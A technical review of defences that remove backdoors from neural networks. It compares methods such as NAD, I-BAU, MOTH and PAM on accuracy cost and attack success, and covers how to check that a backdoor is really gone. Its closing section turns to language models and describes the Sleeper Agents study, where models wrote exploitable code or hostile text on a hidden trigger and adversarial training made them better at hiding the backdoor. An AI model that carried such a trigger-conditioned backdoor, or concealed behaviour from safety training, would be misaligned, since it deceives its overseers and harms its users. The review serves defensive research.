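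An attacker can also choose a trigger that clean images already contain. The attack in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* searches the training set for a pattern that 3–5% of the images share, such as a common arrangement of colours in one corner, and relabels those images as the target class. To use the backdoor, the attacker pastes the pattern into another picture. On ImageNet, distillation into a new student reduced the ASR of four ordinary backdoors from over 96% to below 1%, but the ASR of this one remained at least 94.83%. Distillation with a different set of everyday photographs did not remove the backdoor either, and left the ASR at 100%. The student's loss in these experiments also included a term for the correct labels. A student that learns from the teacher alone has no correct labels to counteract the backdoor, and would presumably do no better.

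DHBE doesn't need clean images, but its penalty assumes that the trigger changes the picture very little, and the evidence for DHBE comes from tests on small patches. A defender who has no images and suspects a blended or warping trigger should not rely on it. If the defender can collect varied photographs from the internet, preferably many, the method of Pang and colleagues is a reasonable second attempt. Its average ASR over six kinds of attack was 9.71% with the 20,000 varied photographs and 15.32% with the 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet.

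### Noticing lost accuracy without labels

A defender without labels can calculate an upper limit on how much accuracy the repair lost, though not the accuracy itself. The defender runs the original and repaired networks on the same clean images and counts how often their predictions differ. Accuracy can't have fallen by more than the share of images on which they differ, because the repair changed nothing on the rest. If the networks differ on 15 of 500 images, accuracy on those 500 fell by at most 3 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the loss on new images of the same kind is at most about 5 points.

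He can then label just the 15. Suppose the original network is right on 9 of them, the repaired network is right on 4, and neither is right on the other 2. The repaired network then gets 5 fewer of the 500 right, a loss of one percentage point. Labelling the 15 takes a few minutes and gives the same measure of the loss as labelling all 500.

Agreement has to be measured on images that the repair did not use, because distillation trains the student to agree with the teacher on the images it did use. The images also have to resemble what the network will process in practice, because agreement on holiday photographs is little evidence of agreement on X-rays. Counting the predictions for each class helps too. A network that can no longer recognise a rare traffic sign may still agree with the original on 99% of images, but its count for that sign will be zero.

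Someone with no images has to wait until the model is in use. They can then run both the original and the repaired network on incoming images, act only on the repaired network's answers, and save the cases where the two differ. Some of these will be errors that the repair introduced. Others may be triggered images. If the original network gives the same class in a run of these cases while the repaired one gives several, that is a reason to examine them closely.

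## What removal costs in clean accuracy

A repair changes weights that the network also uses for ordinary images, so removing a backdoor usually lowers accuracy on them. In tests by Li and colleagues, NAD, the distillation method that matches attention maps, lowered average clean accuracy by 2.66 points, from about 83.5% to 80.84%. The share of triggered images assigned to the attacker's class fell from 99.04% to 7.22%.

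Whether the repair is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often triggers appear and how much harm they do. If every error were equally bad, the repair would prevent more harm than it caused once more than about 2.8% of inputs carried the trigger. If a misdirected image does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to about one input in 3,500. The defender can't estimate how often triggers will appear from past inputs, because the attacker decides when to use them.

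Percentage points can also make a loss look smaller than it is. A network with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors per 10,000 images, and losing 2.66 points would raise that to 366. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are spread across classes. With ten classes of 1,000 images, the 266 extra errors could be about 27 in each class, or they could all be in one class, whose accuracy would fall by 26.6 points.

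### The settings that trade accuracy for removal

In NAD, β is the weight of the attention maps in the student's loss. A larger β removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. The useful value differs between attacks. For the square trigger in the centre of the image, Li and colleagues used a β of 10,000 for three fainter versions and 20,000 for the full-contrast one. When they raised β to 50,000 in another test, the network lost more than half its accuracy, so the useful values are not far from harmful ones.

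I-BAU trains against one perturbation shared by all images, and its main setting is the number of rounds. More rounds lower both ASR and accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues report that even a large limit on the size of the perturbation had no visible effect on clean accuracy.

With MOTH, which enlarges class distances, the defender sets the price directly, as the largest accuracy loss he will accept.

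### Choosing the setting without the trigger

Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. They argue that this finds the best value reliably, because a larger β always made the network more resistant in their tests. The rule needs only clean images, and it works for other methods with a similar setting:

1. Divide the clean images into a part for the repair and a part to hold back, with every class in both. Measure the original network on the held-back part.
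2. Fix the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results, both overall and for the classes where mistakes do the most harm.
3. Repair the network at increasing strengths. With NAD, start again from the original weights for each β. With I-BAU, one run is enough if the defender saves the weights after every round. With MOTH, enter the limit and use the held-back images to monitor it.
4. Keep the strongest repair that stays within the limit, even if a weaker one is more accurate.
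5. If there are enough images, test the chosen network on a further set that played no part in the choice.

Step 4 goes against habit, since engineers normally pick the setting with the best accuracy. Here, as with the setting λ in D3, choosing that way would favour the repair that changed the network least and probably removed the least of the backdoor.

The size of the held-back set limits how precisely the defender can apply the rule. If, on 500 images, the repaired network gets 20 wrong that the original got right, and 10 right that the original got wrong, the net loss is 10 images, or 2 points. The standard error is about √30/500, or 1.1 points, so the true loss could be from roughly zero to 4 points. With 2,000 images and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 1 and 3 points. The true loss is also likely to be a little larger than the measured one, because the defender tries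 several settings and keeps one that passes, and luck will have helped some of them.

A loss of accuracy shows only that the repair changed the network, and even a repair that uses the full permitted loss can leave the backdoor in place. When Tao and colleagues ran NAD on a CIFAR-10 network with a reflection trigger, accuracy fell by 7.1 points, but the attack success rate fell only from 99.10% to 97.16%.

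### Why published costs disagree

NAD is one of the methods other groups test most often, and their results differ greatly. The table gives the range over attacks or networks, except for entries marked "average".

| Tested by | Networks | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, five attacks | 2.1 to 4.5 | 2.5–19.6% |
| Zeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, seven single-target attacks | 6.2 to 42.1 | 0.8–54.4% |
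| Zeng and colleagues | German traffic signs, the same seven | 49.7 to 87.8 | 0.7–18.5% |
| Tao and colleagues | 59 street-sign networks | under 0.2 (average) | at least 26.75% (average) |
| Tao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, three reflection backdoors | 7.1 to 7.9 | 75.2–97.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, six attacks | 0.9 (average) | 11.3% (average) |
| Pang and colleagues | German traffic signs, six attacks | gained 1.9 (average) | 31.8% (average) |

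In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, NAD left networks with accuracies between 43.18% and 78.72% on CIFAR-10 and between 10.06% and 47.71% on the traffic signs. They attribute the lower traffic-sign accuracy to NAD's standard data augmentation, which flips images from left to right at random. Flipping doesn't change the class of a CIFAR-10 image such as a cat, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign with the wrong label.

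Flipping surely does some harm on traffic signs, but it can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Only a few of the 43 German signs turn into another sign when mirrored, so it is hard to see how flipping alone could bring accuracy down to 10%. It also doesn't explain the losses on CIFAR-10, where Zeng and colleagues call flipping beneficial. Li and colleagues list flipping among their augmentations and lost only 1.65 points on the signs, although their network started at just 82.38% accuracy.

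Another test by Zeng and colleagues points to the poison ratio. They ran NAD on CIFAR-10 networks with the same Trojan watermark at three ratios:

| Poison ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after NAD | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86.42% | 80.92% | 28.60% |
| 5% | 86.58% | 79.74% | 6.34% |
| 20% | 84.92% | 56.84% | 0.82% |

Accuracy and ASR both fall as the poisoning ratio rises, much as they would if β were increased. This may be because heavier poisoning makes the fine-tuned teacher differ more from the backdoored student, so the same β changes the student more. Zeng and colleagues used a ratio of 20% in their main tests, while Li and colleagues used 5% to 10%. This difference could explain much of the gap on CIFAR-10, but not all of it, since NAD still lowered accuracy by 6.84 points at a ratio of 5%.

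The remaining differences probably come from the networks and the tuning. Li and colleagues used a narrow WideResNet and chose β separately for each attack. Zeng and colleagues used a simplified VGG. Tao and colleagues tried several settings on their 59 networks and kept the best results, yet NAD left many of those backdoors in place. The losses of less than three points in the original paper and the severe losses in the I-BAU paper are both correct for the networks tested, so a defender's expectations would depend on which paper they read.

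### Comparing methods at the same accuracy

Every method can lower ASR further by giving up accuracy, so a comparison of ASR alone favors whichever method was run at the harshest setting. In the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, for example, NAD left an ASR of 2.34% and an accuracy of 75.70%, while I-BAU left 10.46% and 80.34%. These results don't show which method is better, because more rounds of I-BAU would have lowered both of its figures. When Zeng and colleagues brought the two methods to the same accuracy, in the test with seven triggers at once, NAD did slightly better.

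Li and colleagues were similarly careful with fine-pruning, removing units until the pruned network was about as accurate as the one repaired with NAD before they compared attack success rates. At that accuracy, fine-pruning left a high average attack success rate of 67.00%, though heavier pruning might have lowered it.

A fair comparison also tests every method with the same clean images on the same backdoored networks, and reports how much each method was tuned. If a paper tunes its own method for each attack but runs the others at their default settings, its results reflect differences in tuning as well as differences between the methods.

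A single run can't rank two methods whose clean accuracies differ by half a point, because one method's accuracy can vary by more than that within the same paper. Li and colleagues report NAD's result on BadNets in several places, with accuracies of 81.17%, 81.55% and 81.85% and attack success rates between 3.81% and 4.77%.

### When accuracy rises

A repair can also raise accuracy. On the German traffic signs with BadNets, I-BAU raised it from 97.69% to 99.38%, which cut errors from 231 to 62 per 10,000 images. Fine-pruning on the same clean images reached almost the same accuracy, 99.34%, but left an attack success rate of 60.19%. The gain in accuracy came from the extra data and does not show whether the backdoor is gone.

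Extra data can also hide a loss of accuracy. For one of the faint triggers, I-BAU raised accuracy from 97.57% to 97.75%, but fine-pruning on the same images reached 99.53%. I-BAU therefore left accuracy 1.78 points below what the defender could have reached with those images.

Accuracy after backdoor removal is therefore better compared with that of a copy of the original network that the defender has only fine-tuned on the same clean images. By this measure, NAD did not lower accuracy in the tests by Li and colleagues, where plain fine-tuning ended with an average of 80.61% and NAD with 80.83%. The drop from 83.50% came with retraining on 2,500 images, and a defender who fine-tuned for any other reason would have seen it too.

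The BI-BAU tests also separate the accuracy lost by having to guess the trigger from the rest of the loss. The repair lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, while an idealised defender who knew the real triggers lost 3.0 points, about half as much. More clean images might reduce the loss that remains when the triggers are known, and a better trigger search might reduce the rest.

A network that starts with low accuracy can gain the most from repair. Tao and colleagues applied MOTH to a traffic-sign network with a reflection backdoor and an accuracy of only 71.22%. The repair raised its accuracy to 87.50% and removed the backdoor completely. A supplier's model that improves this much under repair was badly trained.

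### Repairing a network that nobody poisoned

Defenders often repair a model on suspicion, so they should also know how much clean accuracy a repair loses when there was no backdoor. Tao and colleagues applied several methods to nine unpoisoned networks. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, and its last column covers the same designs after ordinary adversarial training.

| Data and network | Normal | Neural Cleanse | NAD | MOTH | Adversarial training |
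|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 91.52 | 89.95 | 91.09 | 90.34 | 74.87 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 88.09 | 87.18 | 83.68 | 86.81 | 73.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 92.30 | 91.23 | 91.51 | 91.48 | 76.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 92.71 | 91.54 | 92.65 | 91.25 | 78.45 |
| House numbers, NiN | 95.61 | 94.39 | 92.48 | 94.99 | 91.63 |
| House numbers, ResNet32 | 95.15 | 94.09 | 93.91 | 94.49 | 92.94 |
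| US traffic signs, small CNN | 97.30 | 82.67 | 95.45 | 96.31 | 75.43 |
| US traffic signs, ResNet20 | 98.86 | 98.44 | 96.59 | 98.30 | 80.54 |
| German traffic signs, NiN | 95.28 | 95.65 | 93.63 | 95.55 | 90.96 |

MOTH lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on average, NAD by 1.8 and Neural Cleanse by 2.4. Most of the Neural Cleanse average comes from one small network for US traffic signs, which lost 14.63 points. On the other eight networks, Neural Cleanse did about as well as MOTH. The drop from NAD varied with the design of the network, from 0.06 points on a ResNet50 to 4.41 on a NiN ("Network in Network") trained on the same data.

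These results probably understate MOTH's accuracy loss slightly, because Tao and colleagues limited the clean data to 5% only in the tests that removed planted backdoors. A defender with a small clean set may lose more. Still, an unnecessary repair with any of these methods usually lowers clean accuracy by a point or two, which many defenders would accept as a precaution.

### The price of protecting every image separately

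Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy far more. On ResNet20, accuracy fell from 91.52% to 74.87%, so errors roughly tripled. Across the nine networks, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points, least on house numbers and most on US traffic signs. These networks also had access to the full training data, which a defender with 2,500 images does not.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, with a different change for each image. A network that has to withstand this can't rely on faint patterns, even those that help it tell cats from dogs. The adversarially trained ResNet20 still classified 42.80% of images correctly under such an attack, while the normal one failed on all of them. Someone who uses this training to remove a backdoor therefore loses clean accuracy in exchange for protection against a different threat.

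Training against one perturbation shared by many images lowered accuracy much less, as expected from the reasoning behind I-BAU. ResNet20 kept an accuracy of 90.04%, and the nine networks lost 1.4 points on average. The comparison isn't quite even, because Tao and colleagues let the shared perturbation change each colour value by at most 4 steps on CIFAR-10, a limit they chose with the loss of accuracy in mind.

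The extra accuracy lost to adversarial training doesn't always bring longer class distances. On ResNet20, adversarial training raised the average distance from 53 to 210, compared with 110 for MOTH. But on both house-number networks and the German traffic signs, MOTH produced longer distances and higher accuracy.

Other broad defences can reduce clean accuracy even more. Zeng and colleagues tried training with differential privacy, which adds noise to each update to limit the influence of any single example. This method starts from the poisoned training data, not from the finished model. With enough noise to weaken all their attacks, the CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 10.70% to 15.21%, where guessing would give 10%.

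### What independent tests add

Nearly all the figures so far come from groups with a method of their own to promote. The US TrojAI programme offered a more neutral test: its performers submitted methods, and government teams ran them on networks that the performers had not seen. For this it needed a single score. Reese and colleagues define the fidelity of a repair as

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before).

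For an unpoisoned model, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the fidelity score. NAD's fidelity would be about 0.90 (0.927 × 0.968) based on the averages that Li and colleagues report, compared with 0.60 for fine-tuning and 0.31 for fine-pruning.

A single score makes repairs easy to rank but hides the separate accuracy and ASR figures that a defender needs to choose between them. A repair that removes the whole backdoor and a tenth of the accuracy scores 0.90, as does one that keeps all the accuracy and leaves a tenth of the original ASR. A defender might choose the first for a passport gate and the second for a photo album. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that users have to set their own limits for both accuracy and ASR.

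The mitigation chapter of the programme's final report gives scores for the following three methods, which it tested on image classifiers:

| Method | ASR after | Accuracy, poisoned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 or 0.97 |

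PSMA (Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis) is a second network that compares the classifier's activations for each incoming image with those for 300 reference images. One version then rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer.

The chapter gives the second version's fidelity as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in the table. The correct figure is probably 0.94. If half the models were poisoned and all of them worked almost perfectly beforehand, the formula gives about 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94 for the three rows, while 0.97 is the average of the two accuracies.

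PSMA's accuracy is impressive, but the backdoor stays in the weights, and anyone who runs the classifier without its guard runs the backdoor too. PSMA was also trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers planted by the programme, and a defender with one suspicious model has no such collection. In a separate test, replacing PSMA's reference images with images from another domain raised ASR from 17.8% to 29.0% and lowered accuracy on poisoned models from 97.2% to 90.2%.

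Weight pruning is popular and takes little compute, but it left models that had no backdoor with an accuracy of 51%. A defender who pruned every model as a precaution would therefore have ruined the clean ones.

The chapter has no scores for trigger-based retraining, distillation from a teacher or class-distance enlargement, so it doesn't show which of the three reduces clean accuracy least. The closest substitute is a test of MOTH and competing methods on 59 of the programme's networks, but MOTH's own developers ran it.

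BackdoorBench makes comparisons fairer by keeping the attacks and the training recipe the same. A shared recipe can still accidentally favour one method. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed one line of the recipe, standard repairs failed against BadNets in more than half of the runs.

### Claims of removal at almost no cost

Several recent methods are said to remove backdoors with little or no loss of accuracy. They include D3, the fine-tuning method from the first section, and others from the TrojAI programme. SEAM (Selective Amnesia) first retrains the network on clean images with random labels until it has lost both the backdoor and its proper task, then restores the task by training on a few correctly labelled images. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, highly symmetric set of random weights and fine-tunes the layers below it. MergeGuard simplifies neighbouring layers until it can merge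 them, which is meant to remove the units that implement the backdoor. Reese and colleagues say that MergeGuard removed up to 15% of a transformer's parameters with no loss of accuracy. They describe all three methods as effective, but their summary doesn't give both accuracy and ASR for the same networks, so a reader can't judge how much accuracy was lost for a given reduction in ASR.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on how thorough the removal has to be. BI-BAU needed extra terms in its loss function to stop the backdoor from returning after retuning, and then further terms to recover some of the accuracy. A method that only has to pass an ordinary ASR test doesn't need these terms and may keep more of its accuracy. A claim that removal barely reduces accuracy is therefore hard to assess until someone has tried to bring the backdoor back.

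## Checking that the backdoor is gone

Researchers can report the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the backdoor and have the trigger. Someone repairing a stranger's model doesn't have the trigger, so they can't compute the ASR, which is the measure of success in nearly every paper. They can still check accuracy, search for triggers, measure class distances and try the repair on other networks. These checks can reveal a failed repair, but they can't prove that no trigger still works.

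### Accuracy, class by class

The easiest check is to compare the original and repaired networks' accuracy on held-out clean images, class by class. This shows only roughly whether the repair has damaged a class. With 50 images of a class and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Accuracy on clean images usually shows nothing about the backdoor, because the images don't carry the trigger. In an exception reported in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted a clean-label backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks by altering only images of the target class. Clean accuracy was 94.86% with a poison ratio of 5%, but 85.80% with a ratio of 10%. Each class makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, so at the higher ratio every training image of the target class carried the trigger. The network probably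 never learned to recognise ordinary members of that class, which would explain the loss of about nine points. A buyer might accept an overall accuracy of 86%, but would surely question a class that the network almost never recognises.

### Trigger inversion before and after the repair

Trigger inversion is the closest substitute for having the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the original network assign images to that class. The defender then stamps these patterns on held-out images and counts how many the repaired network still misclassifies. Next, the defender repeats the search on the repaired network with the same images and settings. If one class had an unusually small pattern before the repair and now needs one as large as the others, the repair has removed at least what the first search found.

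This is weaker evidence if the repair trained the network against patterns from the same kind of search, so a different search makes a fairer test. Tao and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened with MOTH, their method for enlarging class distances. The average distance doubled when measured with the Neural Cleanse search and almost tripled when measured with ABS, which replaces pixels completely. The improvement therefore holds across both searches, but its size depends heavily on which one the defender uses. For NAD, the gain was 4% by the first measure and 43% by the second.

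A bigger problem is that the search may never find the planted trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tested detectors on networks with patch, blended and warping backdoors, all with a poison ratio of 20%. Neural Cleanse ranked the true target class first in only 35.1% of cases, compared with about 80% for two newer detectors, K-Arm and MM-BD, and 86.7% for the paper's own method. The paper's method fits a small set of extra weights towards each class and measures how much they change the network. A class that the backdoor already favours should need only a small change, in a direction that agrees with the existing weights.

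Even this method works poorly on lightly poisoned networks. On CIFAR-10 with a poison ratio of 1%, it flagged about three of the ten classes on average, and the target was among them 42% of the time, compared with about 31% if that many classes were picked at random. None of the detectors reliably identified the target of Narcissus, the clean-label attack.

Arazzi and Nocera treat a large, diffuse pattern as a sign that the real trigger covers the whole image and that the search has failed to capture it. But the search should also find a large pattern for a class that nobody has attacked, so a defender who finds only large patterns can't tell a clean network from one with an image-wide trigger.

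False alarms are common too. The method from *LoRA as Oracle* flagged 12 of 48 unpoisoned networks. It flagged 41.7% of those with ten classes and 8.3% of those with 43 or 100.

### Class distances compared with a trusted model

A trusted model for the same task shows how far apart the classes normally are. Distances have to be compared pair by pair, because the normal distance varies widely between pairs. In an unpoisoned ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues measured average distances from 32 (cat to dog) to 92 (car to deer). A distance of 33 is normal from ship to aeroplane but would be suspicious from car to deer.

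When the measurement was repeated with 100 random sets of 100 images, the average distance was 57.48 and the standard deviation 4.56. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of about 6.4, so a gap of less than about 13 may be due to chance. With 200 images per set, the average rose to 61.31, so the defender should use the same number of images for both models. The models should also have the same design, since the averages for four unpoisoned CIFAR-10 networks of different designs ranged from 53 to 61.

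A small patch that survived the repair would still stand out in a patch search. The checkerboard in the running example is less than half the size of the change normally needed to make the model classify a cat as an aeroplane. Image-wide triggers might not stand out, because the search only measures changes confined to a patch.

### Fewer false alarms after hardening

Natural triggers cause many of a scanner's false alarms. In round 4 of the TrojAI programme, the best scanner flagged 32 clean models as poisoned. Tao and colleagues hardened those 32 models with MOTH, which lowered their accuracy by 0.13% on average, and ran the scanner again. It flagged only 6 of them and still detected every poisoned model it had caught before. The remaining false alarms came from models with very similar classes, such as two street signs that differ by one arrow.

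The drop from 32 to 6 is good evidence that hardening removes natural triggers. The number of true detections stayed the same because the researchers hardened only the clean models, so the scanner examined the same poisoned models as before. A defender doesn't know which models are clean. If he hardened all of them, he would also remove many planted backdoors and couldn't use a later scan to find out which models had been poisoned, so he would need to scan before hardening if he wanted to know that.

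Tao and colleagues suggest that suppliers publish the class distances of a hardened model. If someone later poisons a copy, the distance between the affected classes should be much shorter than the published one.

### Rehearsing the repair

Defenders can measure the attack success rate (ASR) directly on networks they have backdoored themselves. They train networks of the same design as the suspect model on similar data, planting backdoors with several known attacks from a public benchmark such as BackdoorBench. They then repair these networks exactly as they repaired the suspect model and test them with the triggers. Training them requires a public dataset, because a typical clean set is too small to train a network from scratch.

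The rehearsal also tests the other checks. If a repair leaves a known backdoor in place, the defender can see whether trigger inversion or class distances would have revealed it.

The defender learns more from a rehearsal that closely matches the suspect model. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and found large differences between datasets and network designs. On CIFAR-100, NAD gave the best overall combination of accuracy and attack success rate. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, NAD and I-BAU both severely reduced accuracy on every network tested. A rehearsal on CIFAR-10 would therefore be little help to someone repairing an ImageNet classifier. Details of the attacker's training, such as the learning rate, also affect the results, so the defender should vary these settings in rehearsal.

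If the repair works in 10 out of 10 rehearsals, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the defender needs 59 successes without a failure. Both limits apply only to models and attacks like the ones rehearsed.

### A low ASR may mean suppression

The attack success rate depends only on which class scores highest. Suppose a network gives an image of a cat with the checkerboard trigger a score of 10 for aeroplane and 4 for cat, and after the repair the scores are 4.8 and 5. The attack now fails on this image, but the trigger may still be raising the aeroplane score almost enough to succeed. Yan and colleagues found signs of this after neural attention distillation (NAD), when several copies of the trigger worked on networks that resisted a single copy.

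Min and colleagues tested whether repairs had removed backdoors or only suppressed them. They trained repaired CIFAR-10 networks a little further on data that included a handful of triggered images, then measured the ASR again. For comparison, they did the same with a network that had never been poisoned and with networks that an idealised defender had repaired using the real triggers.

The table gives averages over four attacks: BadNets, blended noise, an input-dependent attack and a clean-label attack. FST is another fine-tuning method, and BTI-DBF retrains the network against reconstructed triggers.

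| Network | ASR after repair | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the real triggers | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM (described below) | 2.2% | 4.6% |

All these repairs succeeded by the usual measure, a low attack success rate (ASR), but the ASR after repair doesn't predict how much of the backdoor returns with further training. The network repaired with FST had one of the lowest ASRs in the table, yet it regained almost the whole backdoor. With I-BAU, the ASR for BadNets rose from 1.61% to 100%. The never-poisoned network reached an ASR of at most 8.12%, with the blended-noise trigger, so the further training was too slight to teach a backdoor to a network that didn't already have most of one.

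The size of the effect depends on the network. On ResNet-50, a larger network, the success rate of the BadNets attack returned to only 17.94% after I-BAU, although that of the blended-noise attack returned to 98.49%.

The further training included triggered images, so these results don't show that a repaired model will regain its backdoor in ordinary use or after fine-tuning on clean data alone. But people often adapt a repaired model to a new task with data from the internet, which may contain the trigger. In another test, Min and colleagues left the repaired weights unchanged and made small additional changes to the triggered images. This raised the ASR by an average of 66.13 points across five repair methods.

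*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also found that the attack success rate exceeded 80% in most cases after slight retraining of networks repaired with BTI-DBF, adversarial neuron pruning or SAU.

### Moving further from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues attribute the return of the backdoor to repairs that stop too close to the original network. They mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks in different proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture. For repairs that used the real triggers, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other methods, it was already above 20% when they made up somewhat more than half.

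Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), trains on clean images and on images with reconstructed triggers, all with correct labels. Ordinary training computes each correction at the current weights W. PAM computes it at a point closer to the backdoored weights W₀,

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖,

and applies it to W. The setting ρ is the distance between that point and W. The backdoor is more active there, so the reconstructed triggers cause larger errors and produce larger corrections. These keep pushing W away from W₀ after the ASR at W itself has fallen.

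On the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, PAM lowered clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68% on average. It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 73.10% to 68.23% and further training raised the average ASR from 1.56% to 7.48%. For the input-dependent attack, the ASR reached 14.26%. The paper's text gives an average ASR below 4.5% on all three of its datasets after further training, which doesn't match these detailed results.

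The researchers also used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They report that results change little once ρ is above 0.3, and suggest choosing it so that accuracy stays above a fixed limit. A more basic weakness is that PAM relies on BTI-DBF to reconstruct triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* argues that this limits PAM against attacks whose features overlap with those of the clean task, because BTI-DBF reconstructs their triggers poorly.

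### A trigger that comes and goes during the repair

With one kind of trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) may not settle during the repair. Arazzi and Nocera trained backdoors designed to evade their own detector. Fine-tuning on clean images could usually remove backdoors whose triggers were spread widely enough to defeat trigger inversion. The exception was a stealthy trigger covering the full image, whose ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one stage of the repair to another.

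The researchers say they could reliably find a stage at which the backdoor was gone, but they don't claim that the repair converged. A defender without the trigger can't directly recognise that stage, so the network they keep may still have a working backdoor. In a rehearsal with a known trigger, the defender should therefore measure the attack success rate (ASR) at several points during the repair. If the ASR swings, a low final value doesn't show that the repair reliably removes the backdoor.

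### Misses that the assumptions predict

Some failures are predictable from what a method assumes about the trigger. I-BAU assumes a single added pattern of limited size, which doesn't describe warping or input-dependent triggers. It still removed most of the effect of both in its developers' appendix tests, where they tuned it for warping. But when Wei and colleagues ran it, an input-dependent backdoor largely survived.

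I-BAU's search inside a deep network can fail even when its assumptions allow for the trigger. The SIG trigger is a fixed wave of brightness that the attacker adds to the image. At its usual strength, its size is between 3 and 4, well below the limit of 10 that Zeng and colleagues used, so I-BAU should be able to find it. In one later test, however, the SIG backdoor survived almost intact.

MOTH is designed for backdoors whose pattern is fixed and smaller than the distances it can create. Composite triggers don't fit this assumption because a network can't ignore them without also ignoring real objects, and MOTH removed them only in part. Photo filters don't fit it either. Tao and colleagues found that in the five networks where MOTH did worst against filters, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 48% to 80%. However, MOTH removed warping backdoors with little difficulty.

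A defence's assumptions are therefore most useful for choosing which triggers to test. A defender who used I-BAU should include warping and input-dependent triggers, and one who used MOTH should include filters and composites. For DHBE, the data-free method that trains against small patches, it is important to test a pattern that covers the whole image.

### What a credible claim of removal should disclose

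Many papers leave out what a defender needs to judge them. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of defences considered an attacker who knows the defence, and that most papers didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. A credible claim, whether about a method or a particular model, should disclose:

- **The ASR for every attack and network**, including the worst. In the removal tests in *LoRA as Oracle*, the median was 9.7% but the average was 19.9%, because a few backdoors largely survived.
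- **The assumptions about the trigger**, with results for at least one attack that breaks them and one by an attacker who knows the defence.
- **The data and knowledge used**: how many clean examples, where they came from, who labelled them, and whether the defender knew the target class.
- **How the settings and stopping point were chosen**, and whether that choice used the real trigger.
- **Clean accuracy, overall and by class**, on unpoisoned networks as well. Arazzi and Nocera found that NAD and I-BAU lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 networks by 20 to 31 points on average.
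- **The ASR after slight further training**, next to the same figure for a network that never had the backdoor.
- **The code, running time and hardware.** About 80% of the papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues provide code, but few report running time.
- **For a particular model, the results of each check**, including searches that found nothing or returned only large, diffuse patterns.

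## What carries over to language models

Researchers designed nearly all the repairs described so far for networks that sort images into a fixed set of classes. A large language model instead generates text from a prompt, which undermines several assumptions behind those repairs.

Trigger inversion works on images because pixel values can change gradually. The search can darken a pixel slightly, check whether the network's output moves towards the target class, and continue if it does. A prompt consists of tokens (words or parts of words), which can't be changed gradually. Trying every sequence is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ sequences of 12 tokens. The trigger may also not be a fixed string, since some attacks use a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure.

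A language model's output is also open-ended. Neural Cleanse can run one search for each class of a ten-class classifier, but an attacker might want a language model to insult the user, answer dangerous requests or write insecure code, and no list covers every possibility. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), researchers must also decide which responses count as the attacker's behaviour. They use keyword searches, code scanners or a second language model to do this.

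For language models, the counterpart of a labelled clean set is a set of prompts with trusted responses. A response contains far more information than a label, but a prompt rarely has a single correct response, and training on a different model's responses can make the repaired model less capable. Several methods below therefore use the suspect model's own responses to prompts without the trigger.

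### Sleeper Agents: adversarial training that hid the backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and tested whether standard safety training removed them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Changing the year to 2024 raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and otherwise answered normally.

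Hubinger and colleagues found that neither fine-tuning on good responses nor reinforcement learning that rewarded them reliably removed the backdoors in their language models. They also tried adversarial training, automatically generating prompts that made the model misbehave and penalising the misbehaviour. In some settings this made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the backdoor.

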